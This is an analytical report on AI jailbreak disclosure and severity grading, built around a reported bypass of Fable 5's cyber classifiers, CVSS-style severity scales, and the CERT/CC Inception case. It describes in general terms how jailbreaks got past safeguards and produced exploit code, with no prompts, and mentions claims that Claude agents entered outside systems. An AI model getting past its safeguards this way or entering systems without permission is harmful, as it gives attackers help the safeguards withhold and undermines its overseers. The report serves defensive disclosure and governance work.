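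This is a sensible way to test for uplift. Kimi K2.7 matters most because anyone can download it and run it without its developer's supervision. Techzine concluded that attackers could have been finding flaws like these for months, and agreed with Anthropic that the jailbreak was "minor" at most. But it admitted knowing very little about the specifics, so its agreement adds little independent evidence.

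The comparison has three weaknesses.

The comparison with weaker models covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. If those flaws are easy to find, strong and weak models will both find them, and the comparison won't show how much more the strong model can do. Amazon's researchers may also have stopped once they had shown that the technique worked, so weaker models could match their examples without matching everything the technique could unlock.

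Hindsight may also have made the task easier for the weaker models. Finding a flaw in a large program is much harder than recognising it after someone has pointed to the right few lines. Anthropic does not say how much code it gave these models, what it told them, how many attempts they needed, or whether any of them also needed a jailbreak. The number of attempts matters because a model that finds a flaw once in 50 attempts "could" find it, but is much less useful to an attacker than one that finds it every time.

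Finally, the company ran the test itself, while the government was keeping Anthropic's best public model off the market. Outsiders would have more reason to trust the results if someone else had repeated the test, though this doesn't make the results wrong.

### A more informative comparison

A better test would use vulnerabilities that are hard enough to separate the models. The tester would compare three things: the best model an attacker can already use, Fable 5 with the jailbreak, and Mythos 5, which shows roughly what the underlying model can do with fewer safeguards. The result could be expressed as:

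share of the gap opened = (jailbroken Fable 5 − best alternative) ÷ (Mythos 5 − best alternative)

Suppose the test has 100 unpublished vulnerabilities, of which the best alternative finds 40 and Mythos 5 finds 80. If the jailbroken Fable 5 finds 42, the jailbreak has closed 5 percent of the gap between them, and calling it minor is reasonable. If it finds 70, the jailbreak has closed 75 percent, and an attacker has gained most of what the safeguards were supposed to withhold. In either case, weaker models could still reproduce every example in a report of the jailbreak.

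Anthropic says that Amazon's technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". Anthropic may have tested this on harder problems, but the results it describes concern only the flaws in the report.

Outsiders could check part of Anthropic's comparison without learning the jailbreak. To test whether a weaker model finds a particular flaw, they need the vulnerable code and a fixed set of instructions, but not the prompt that got past Fable 5's classifiers. Once the software's makers had fixed the flaws, Amazon or Anthropic could publish the code so that anyone could repeat the test on Kimi K2.7. Repeating the Fable 5 half of the comparison would be harder because Anthropic has changed the classifiers.

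### The case for the directive

Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model, so only its safeguards kept those abilities from the public. Techzine quotes a claim that the US National Security Agency had a Mythos model breaking into classified systems "not in weeks, but in hours". The claim helps explain why officials would take a gap in the safeguards seriously, but it doesn't show that Amazon's technique unlocked any of those abilities.

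The government also had to act on what it knew on June 12, which was that someone had got past the safeguards of a three-day-old model and obtained exploit code. Anthropic didn't publish its comparison with weaker models until June 30, and in the meantime anyone who discovered the same technique could have been trying it on harder targets. Suspending the model guarded against an attack that couldn't be undone, and the government could lift the suspension if the problem turned out to be minor.

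Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the Fable 5 case an "alleged narrow cyber jailbreak" and argue that even limited jailbreaks are dangerous in high-risk fields. An attacker who needs help with only one difficult step does not need a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic's own rules provide another argument. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of the cybersecurity tasks that its classifiers should block or allow, divided into four categories:

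- **Prohibited use**, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power grid.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as developing exploits, which professional testers do legitimately but which also helps attackers.
- **Low-risk dual use**, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find.
- **Benign use**, such as debugging.

If Anthropic's comparison is right, most of what Amazon obtained fits the low-risk category. The demonstration code is harder to place there because Anthropic lists "exploit development" as high-risk. Anthropic makes an allowance for vulnerabilities that other models can find, but not for easy exploits. Security professionals often write a short demonstration to prove that a flaw is real, so Anthropic can fairly call the work routine, but it also says it expects Fable 5 to block such work.

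These arguments justify an urgent investigation more easily than they justify the measure the government chose. The directive targeted foreign nationals, although an American attacker could have used the same technique. It also covered Mythos 5, which only trusted partners could use. And if Kimi K2.7 could produce the same results, foreigners could still get those results by downloading that model. In that case, suspending Fable 5 would have protected people only against whatever else the technique might have unlocked.

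The suspension also hurt security, because defenders use the same tools to find flaws in their own software. Techzine suggests that the episode also frightened OpenAI into releasing GPT-5.6 in stages.

The government's decision to lift the controls doesn't show who was right, because officials may have decided the bypass was minor, or may have thought it was serious and been satisfied with the new classifier.

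### What CAISI reportedly concluded

Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI models, tried both the original and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, so praise for the original safeguards would be awkward for a government that had just restricted the model. The praise would therefore be quite persuasive if CAISI had published it.

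Outsiders have only Anthropic's one-sentence summary of CAISI's view. It leaves out most of what a useful verdict contains, such as the number of attempts and how CAISI judged success. It also covers the safeguards as a whole, which can be extraordinarily strong and still have one serious weakness, so we can't infer from it how severe Amazon's bypass was.

FAR.AI's leaderboard can't settle the question either. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 after Anthropic had added the new classifier, and it looked only for universal jailbreaks, whereas Amazon's may have been narrow.

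The table shows who made the main claims and what interest they had.

| Claim | Who made it | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| The bypass worked | Amazon, and Anthropic agreed | Little, since Anthropic was admitting a flaw |
| Weaker models could do the same | Anthropic | It wanted the controls lifted and chose the test |
| The original safeguards were very strong | Anthropic, describing CAISI's view | It was summarising a favourable verdict about its own product |
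| The new classifier blocks over 99 percent of attempts | Anthropic | It tested its own fix |
| The bypass was minor | Anthropic, and Techzine agreed | Techzine had no obvious stake but knew few details |

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic argued that the dispute had been so difficult partly because the industry had no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity. In response, it developed a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale covers only jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking.

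The CJS scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get the level.

**Capability gain** is how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with the tools he already has. The highest score, 4, is for output that is expert-level or significantly speeds up experts, and that would have severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output lowers the score, because if only a few of the model's answers work and it takes an expert to pick them out, the attacker still has to supply much of the expertise himself.

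**Breadth** is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack a technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.

**Ease of weaponization** is how little work it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack. The assessor assumes the attacker already knows the technique. A jailbreak that works on the first or second try scores high, and one that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low.

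**Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns expertise in prompting AI models. A jailbreak could be very hard to use and still give an expert hacker something valuable.

If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise, the total from the four axes sets a minimum level, which assessors can use their judgement to raise but not lower. Anthropic suggests raising it when a single output is dangerous enough to need a response by itself, when nobody can fix the problem soon, or when the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another.

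Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. It imagines one jailbroken model finding the flaw then, when no other tool could, and another finding it today, when every scanner detects it. The present-day jailbreak is CJS-0 because the attacker gains nothing from it, even though both models do the same thing.

### Scoring the Amazon report

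The two accounts of Amazon's report lead to very different scores.

| Axis | If Anthropic is right | If the technique unlocked more than other models offer |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, so scoring stops | Above zero, depending on the hardest task it unlocked |
| Breadth | Not scored | Probably above zero, since the model identified several vulnerabilities |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | High if the prompt needs little skill, lower if the attacker must do much of the remaining work |
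| Discoverability | Not scored | Zero while Amazon keeps it confidential, higher if it becomes public |
| Result | CJS-0 | Probably CJS-1 or above, and assessors could raise it |

The severity rating depends almost entirely on capability gain, so the comparison with weaker models matters most. If Fable 5 gave an attacker even slightly more help than the alternatives did, the assessor has to score the other three axes, and the severity level could rise quickly. The rule therefore needs a careful definition of zero capability gain.

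The rule also favours the position Anthropic had already taken in the dispute. Severity ought to depend on uplift, but measuring uplift against rival models can have odd results. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models and someone jailbreaks both. Each company could say that the jailbreak of its model adds nothing, because an attacker could use the other company's model. Both jailbreaks would be rated CJS-0, and neither company would have much reason to fix its model, although attackers would have gained a great deal. To prevent this, assessors should count a rival model as an existing tool only if it gives the same help without a jailbreak, or if attackers can easily remove its safeguards.

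The score can also fall simply because other developers release stronger models. That drop accurately reflects what one jailbreak adds, but a low score doesn't mean attackers have little help available overall.

### How secrecy affects the score

If Amazon's technique provided any capability gain, publishing it could have raised its severity level, because its discoverability score would no longer be zero. Scoring it this way is reasonable as a description of immediate risk.

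A reporter's silence doesn't stop other people from finding the same technique. Anthropic's draft gives a zero to techniques that take months of specialist work "and/or" stay with a trusted reporter, and a full score to techniques so easy to find that they might as well be public. A simple technique known only to a trusted reporter seems to fit both descriptions. Techzine reports that Amazon's technique was very simple, so this overlap could have been a problem in scoring it. It would be safer to estimate how long an independent attacker would take to find the technique, and to give little credit for the reporter's discretion if that is only a few days.

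Under the present wording, someone who reports a jailbreak privately also gets a lower score, and may get a slower response, than someone who posts the same prompt online. A claimant could threaten to publish to make the finding seem more urgent. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10, separates a flaw's basic severity from changing circumstances, such as whether attack code is in circulation. Jailbreak assessors could likewise publish one score for what a technique does and another for how likely attackers are to have it.

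A tester can measure capability gain and breadth without learning the method, by examining the answers for the first and setting fresh tasks in a blind test for the second. Ease of weaponization is harder to judge without the prompts, because a claimant could hide how much skill and how many retries they needed. Discoverability is harder still, because an assessor can't estimate how easily others would find a technique without knowing what it is. A confidential reviewer would therefore have to score those last two axes.

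### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an organisation backed by leading AI developers, released version 1.0 of its own framework. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as a CVSS-style rating system. Like Anthropic's draft, it applies to jailbreaks that get past cybersecurity safeguards.

Kumari, in *Explained*, lists four factors that closely match Anthropic's axes. Kumari also uses the name "capability gain", but calls breadth "capability scope", ease of weaponization "ease of deployment", and discoverability "ease of discovery".

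Some of the definitions may also have changed. Kumari describes capability gain as the "new or restricted capability" that a jailbreak unlocks. In Anthropic's draft, it is how far the jailbreak goes beyond existing tools. If the Forum counts a restricted capability even when other models offer it freely, Amazon's technique would no longer score zero, because it unlocked something that Fable 5 was supposed to block. In Kumari's summary, capability scope also covers how powerful the capability is, as well as how many tasks it helps with, and ease of discovery includes how easily others could find and reproduce the technique.

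The Forum calls version 1.0 an initial release. It plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks and has invited public comments until December 21, 2026.

A common severity scale is useful. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that when a security problem will never be fully solved, people need a standard way to discuss severity so they can decide what to deal with first. The security industry took two decades to learn this about software flaws.

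According to Kumari, Microsoft says people should judge an incident by its consequences, such as whether someone gained unauthorised access, and not by the jailbreak technique alone. The same jailbreak could be harmless in a simple chatbot and very damaging in an AI agent that can read a company's files. But a government deciding whether to restrict a model can't wait for the consequences, so it needs some estimate of what the technique makes possible.

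The larger objection is that developers are writing the scale they will use to grade their own products. Techzine accused Anthropic of trying to write a rulebook for the whole industry. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint that developers have a commercial interest in low severity ratings applies even if everyone uses the same published scale. A shared scale makes it harder to invent a convenient standard after the fact, but the assessor still has to decide which existing tools to compare the jailbreak with and how much effort to put into testing it.

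Moving the work from Anthropic to the Forum helps only a little. In *The AI Security Landscape*, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director describes the organization as an "industry-supported non-profit" with six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Both companies involved in the Fable 5 report are members. Rival developers may keep one another from making the worst excuses, but all six benefit if governments come to regard most jailbreaks as minor.

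Developers could reduce this problem by publishing the score on each axis and explaining it. Outsiders could then dispute a particular judgement, such as a zero for capability gain, instead of arguing about whether a jailbreak was "minor". For any case serious enough to lead a government to restrict a model, someone other than the developer should choose the comparison models, set the tasks and publish the result.

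## Staged disclosure

Amazon's report on Fable 5 is still unpublished, although Anthropic says it has fixed the problem. In software security, coordinated disclosure would usually set a publication date for a report like this, at the end of an agreed period of secrecy called an embargo. The procedure came out of a long dispute between researchers, who complained that companies ignored private reports, and companies, which objected that public reports helped criminals.

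### How it works for software

The finder sends a report, the developer acknowledges it, and the two agree on an embargo. The developer then fixes the flaw, and someone publishes the details. When a flaw affects many companies, the finder can ask a coordinator to manage the process. The best-known coordinator is CERT/CC, founded in 1988 after the Morris worm, an early self-spreading program, disrupted much of the internet. The main advantage of a coordinator, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it, is that no single company owns the flaw or can suppress it forever.

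The deadline gives companies a reason to act. CERT/CC has long used a default of 45 days, after which it publishes whether or not a fix exists, though it sometimes publishes earlier or later. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. If the company fixes the flaw in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing details so that users can install the fix. In 2025 it also began announcing, about a week after each report, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire.

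### A timeline for a jailbreak

Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak for a hosted model and agrees to a 45-day embargo.

| Day | What happens | Who knows the method | What people can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The claimant publishes a commitment to his prompts, test plan and results | The claimant | Nothing yet, but the date is on record |
| 1 | He sends the developer a full report | The claimant and the developer | The developer can test whether the jailbreak exists, works on the deployed version, and works often and broadly |
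| 5 | The developer says publicly that it has reproduced the jailbreak | The same people | The public has the developer's word that it exists and which version it affects |
| 6–20 | An independent reviewer tests the method, and experts read the answers | The reviewer too | The reviewer can measure how often and how broadly it works, and the experts can judge whether the answers are useful |
| 21 | The developer changes its classifiers | The same people | The reviewer can test the fix, but nobody outside the company can test the old safeguards |
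| 45 | The claimant opens the commitment and publishes the method without the dangerous answers | Everyone | Readers can check the date and study the method, but can't repeat the original test |

Independent testers have to test a jailbreak of a hosted model before the developer deploys the fix, which in this case happens more than three weeks before publication. Most outside checking of ordinary software starts on publication day.

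A quick fix protects the public but destroys the claimant's evidence. He shouldn't ask the developer to wait, but he can line up a reviewer before he sends the report. A blind test takes only a few hours once both sides have agreed on the rules.

A 45-day embargo would also outlast Anthropic's usual 30-day retention of Fable 5 traffic, so the claimant should ask the company on day 1 to preserve the logs of his tests.

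### When there is no complete fix

A software fix can remove a flaw entirely, but a jailbreak fix often only lowers the technique's success rate. If a fix stopped 99 percent of attempts, roughly the rate Anthropic reports for Amazon's technique, and attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. How much that matters depends on what the successful attempts reveal.

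A fix can also block legitimate work. According to Willison (2026), Moussouris confirmed that the Fable 5 bypass hardly differed from a routine programming request. A classifier that reliably stops such requests will probably also block many from honest programmers.

If the developer can't fully fix a jailbreak, the claimant can announce it first and release the prompts later. On day 45, he would disclose that the jailbreak exists and still works, and how severe a reviewer judged it to be. He would withhold the prompts until a fix arrived. The developer would still have a reason to meet the deadline, because the announcement would be embarrassing, but attackers would learn very little from it.

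Under this plan, a developer willing to put up with one bad news story could still leave the jailbreak unfixed. The reviewer could keep up the pressure by rerunning the test every few months and publishing whether the jailbreak still worked.

Even a short embargo carries a risk for users, because it binds only the people who agreed to it. The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026) reports that some people who find jailbreaks hoard them. One of them may already have the same technique, and users who don't know about it can't take precautions.

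### When several developers are affected

The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (April 25, 2025) shows how an embargo works when a jailbreak affects several companies' models. The note describes two techniques in general terms, without the prompts. One, which its finder called Inception, worked on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

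| Developer | Date CERT/CC notified it | Days before publication | Statement in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | March 6 | 50 | Yes |
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI | March 6 | 50 | No |
| Meta | March 18 | 38 | No |
| X (Grok) | April 8 | 17 | No |

X had about a third as much time as most of the others. The note also lists Microsoft's Copilot as affected but has no entry showing when anyone told Microsoft.

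The note says various developers provided statements and changed their services, but it prints only DeepSeek's statement. DeepSeek agreed the technique was a jailbreak but said it wasn't a flaw in the system's architecture. The note records DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by Inception, even though it names DeepSeek among the affected services. Readers can't tell which companies fixed the problem, or when.

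Telling more companies also makes a leak more likely. If each company has an independent 3 percent chance of leaking the method during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak rises from 3 percent with one company to about 22 percent with eight. Accepting that risk is still usually better than leaving seven companies uninformed, but it is a reason to notify everyone on the same day and keep the embargo short.

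The embargo also needs a fixed end date. If it lasts until every company has a fix, the slowest one determines when publication happens, and a company that never replies can delay it indefinitely. But publishing the prompts on a fixed date would expose the customers of any company that still lacks a fix. The coordinator can instead publish each company's progress on the agreed date and release the prompts later, if at all.

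Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can improve the next version but can't fix the copies they already have. Publishing a jailbreak for such a model will always help some attackers. The added harm may be small, because someone with a downloaded copy can often remove its safeguards by further training instead.

### The Inception jailbreak in November 2026

Publishing after a fix is safe only if the fix lasts. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report from December 5, describes a researcher's claim that a fix did not last. He and colleagues from CERT/CC's parent institute had found seven ways to jailbreak language models, two of which worked on Claude. He reported both to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". A few days before the company's stock market debut, he tried one of them, Inception, again. He says that exactly the same prompts jailbroke Claude and that Anthropic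 did not answer his messages about it.

The researcher is evidently David Kuszmar. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) credits him, with a slightly different spelling, with reporting Inception, and the Greek report links to his article in *IEEE Spectrum*. In that article, *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026), Kuszmar describes weaknesses across nearly all major language models and calls for slower deployment and more openness. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) gives November 19 as the planned date of the stock market debut, so he must have repeated the test in mid-November, about 20 months after CERT/CC notified Anthropic.

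Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly, and no independent confirmation is known. Kuszmar's record counts in his favour, since CERT/CC thought his earlier report sound enough to publish. The timing guaranteed attention, which is a reason for some caution. According to iGuRu.gr, he also links the jailbreak to incidents in which Claude agents got into outside computer systems. That is a separate claim, and showing that Inception still works would not support it.

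Even if he is right about the prompts, "resolved" could have several explanations. Anthropic may have closed the report without fixing anything. It may have fixed the models it offered at the time and then released new ones without the fix, or loosened a classifier that was blocking too much harmless work. It may also have decided that the answers weren't dangerous enough to block. CERT/CC rated the two jailbreaks as low severity on their own, though it warned that their effect on so many services increased the risk.

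Unlike most old jailbreak claims, this one was easy to check when he made it, because it concerned a model people could still use. CERT/CC handled the original report and should have the prompts. Its staff could have run them on the current Claude in an afternoon and confirmed that they worked unchanged, without revealing anything new to the public.

Software companies run regression tests on every new version to check that old flaws haven't returned. AI developers could do the same with reported jailbreaks. They could also publish how many old jailbreaks worked again on each new model, which would give outsiders a better idea of what "resolved" means.

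### How evidence expires

Most claimants find that their jailbreak stops working, and then they can no longer prove it ever did. The developer may fix it without telling anyone. Anthropic says that its Fable 5 classifiers may change in response to feedback, so an unrelated adjustment could also block the technique. Eventually the developer retires the model, and outsiders can no longer run it.

Willison describes a case in which researchers found a way to extract the model reasoning that developers hide from users. They told the companies, all of which acknowledged the report, and afterwards the researchers could no longer repeat the attack. They had saved long extracts of the reasoning, which they published with their paper. Without those records, the paper would have been much harder to believe.

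A sceptic who tries the published prompts after the developer's fix learns almost nothing from a failure. Suppose the fix stops 99 percent of attempts. A new attempt will then fail 99 percent of the time if the claim was true, and always if it was false. Someone who was 50 percent confident in the claim should still be 49.7 percent confident after one failure. Developers and journalists should therefore not treat a failed rerun as a refutation unless they know that the safeguards have not changed.

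The most complete remedy is for the developer to keep a frozen copy of the system, including the model, classifiers, settings and any hidden instructions. A reviewer could then repeat the test months later in a closed environment. Storing the files is cheap, but keeping them working takes staff time and expensive hardware. Outsiders also have to trust that the copy matches what customers used.

Retained logs are easier to provide. They can show what the claimant sent, which model answered and how many attempts he made. The developer could publish a hash of the logs when it receives the report, so that it can't change them unnoticed later. A claimant who doesn't expect cooperation can make his own notarized record with a system such as TLSNotary.

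A signed acknowledgement from the developer may be the best arrangement. Many developers already reply to reports, but often only to confirm receipt. A useful acknowledgement could read: "On May 4 we received a file with this hash. We tried its prompts on the version then available to customers and obtained prohibited answers to 22 of 30 requests. We changed our classifiers on May 20." A digital signature would let anyone confirm that the developer wrote it. The developer could give the claimant the test result before the fix and let him publish it after the embargo.

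Developers have a legal reason to avoid writing such things down. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence", and suggest that some companies may ignore reports for this reason. As evidence that developers worry about liability, they note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill to limit it in cases of mass harm, though the company later withdrew its support. But an understaffed safety team would explain any particular unanswered report just as well. If a developer won't sign, a coordinator that has reproduced the jailbreak could sign instead.

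### What developers' reporting channels allow

Coordinated disclosure also requires someone at the company to receive the report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reviewed the options in August 2026.

| Developer and subject | How to report a jailbreak | What the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, weapons of mass destruction | Apply to a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement | Nothing without OpenAI's consent |
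| Anthropic, weapons of mass destruction | Apply to a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement | Nothing without Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, hacking with Fable 5 | Submit to an open, unpaid programme | The findings, after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic |
| Google | Use the feedback buttons or a legal complaint form | No agreed terms |
| Meta | No jailbreak programme | No agreed terms |
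| SpaceXAI | Write to a general safety address | No agreed terms |

Google's feedback buttons let a user mark an answer as unsafe, but the user gets no acknowledgement and can't follow what happens next. On the legal form, the user explains why an answer was unlawful, with no promise of action. Neither has a suitable place to describe a technique that works on hundreds of requests.

SpaceXAI excludes problems with the model itself from its security bounty and refers people to its safety address. Barton-Cooper sent his October 2025 report there. The automated reply shows what day his message arrived, but not that anyone read it or that the jailbreak worked. A researcher in his position could give the evidence to a coordinator or an independent reviewer, who could at least test it before it expired.

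Institutions have only slightly more success with developers than individuals do. Gleave says that developers listen to FAR.AI, which tests unreleased models for several of them. The developers still dispute its severity ratings, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't promise to act on a particular finding.

### Non-disclosure agreements

Developers have good reasons to want some details kept confidential even after a fix. If the report contains instructions for making a weapon, someone could still copy them. The prompts may also help attackers find a variant that the fix doesn't cover.

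These reasons justify different periods of secrecy. A developer can fairly ask to keep the dangerous answers secret permanently and the prompts secret until it has dealt with the likely variants. The reasons don't justify permanently hiding that a jailbreak existed, how severe it was or how long the fix took. OpenAI's terms nevertheless cover all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

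Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower agreements that would keep the full prompts and harmful answers confidential but let researchers notify governments and other affected developers, and describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. This would remove most of the secrecy that benefits only the company, with little extra risk to the public.

Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks already works much like this. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, and can also report it to other companies. Anthropic runs the programme through HackerOne, which many software companies use to receive reports of flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic was more open with this programme because the government had just restricted Fable 5 and the company needed to show that it handled reports well.

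That probably played a part, but there is also a practical reason to treat the subjects differently. Software companies can fix the flaws a jailbroken model finds, which makes its answers much less useful to attackers. Nobody can do the same for instructions about a dangerous pathogen. This supports stricter rules for biology answers, but it doesn't explain why a researcher can't say that he found a jailbreak two years ago.

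Overly strict terms may also drive researchers away. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a Hacker News user who was interested in OpenAI's biology bounty but thought the agreement was "a lot to ask". A few comments can't show how many skilled people stay away. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious finder may sell a jailbreak on the black market. The cyber programme is open but unpaid, so it solves only part of that problem.

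### Safe harbour

Testing a jailbreak usually breaks the developer's rules, because the tester has to ask for prohibited help. The developer could ban the tester's account or, in principle, sue. A ban could also leave the tester without access to the conversations needed as evidence.

Many software companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to punish researchers who look for flaws in good faith and follow certain rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that these promises may not cover jailbreaks, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from the programmes that offer safe harbour. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) calls on AI developers to offer safe harbour for a broad range of flaws, along with a standard report form and a shared system for sending reports to everyone affected.

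A safe harbour needs limits, or an attacker could claim to be a researcher after being caught. The developer could require researchers to report a jailbreak within a few days of finding it, request no more dangerous material than they need to demonstrate it, and keep that material private. A dated commitment would also help, since it could show that a researcher was documenting tests before the developer noticed the account.

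### Proposals for a shared clearinghouse

Some developers can already warn one another through the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement. The Forum's *Publications* page lists the agreement's announcement in March 2025 and a progress update in February 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to disclose how much its members use the agreement. The agreement covers only those members, and three of the eight services that Inception affected came from companies outside the Forum: DeepSeek, Mistral AI and X.

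FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that Longpre, Zhu and their colleagues released in July 2026, sends reports from outsiders into CERT/CC's coordination process. Finders therefore do not have to fill in a separate form for every company. The tool is at an early stage, and companies can choose whether to respond. The Inception note suggests that many may not respond, at least publicly.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to go further and set up an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would accept reports all year, check who submitted them, and grade them against a common standard with help from outside specialists. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once, under a limited embargo. After the embargo, it would help finders publish, pay them from a fund provided by the developers, and release statistics for each model.

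The clearinghouse could also preserve evidence by reproducing each jailbreak on the day it arrived, before any developer had time to change its safeguards, and signing a dated record of the result. The finder would then have proof even if the developer fixed the flaw and never replied.

The clearinghouse would hold a large collection of working jailbreaks, which would make it an attractive target for thieves and foreign intelligence services. Deleting the harmful answers after grading would reduce the damage from a break-in, but the clearinghouse would still need the prompts to test new models. If developers funded it voluntarily, a company that disliked its grades could stop paying, so the clearinghouse would need long-term funding commitments or some public money before its first serious dispute.
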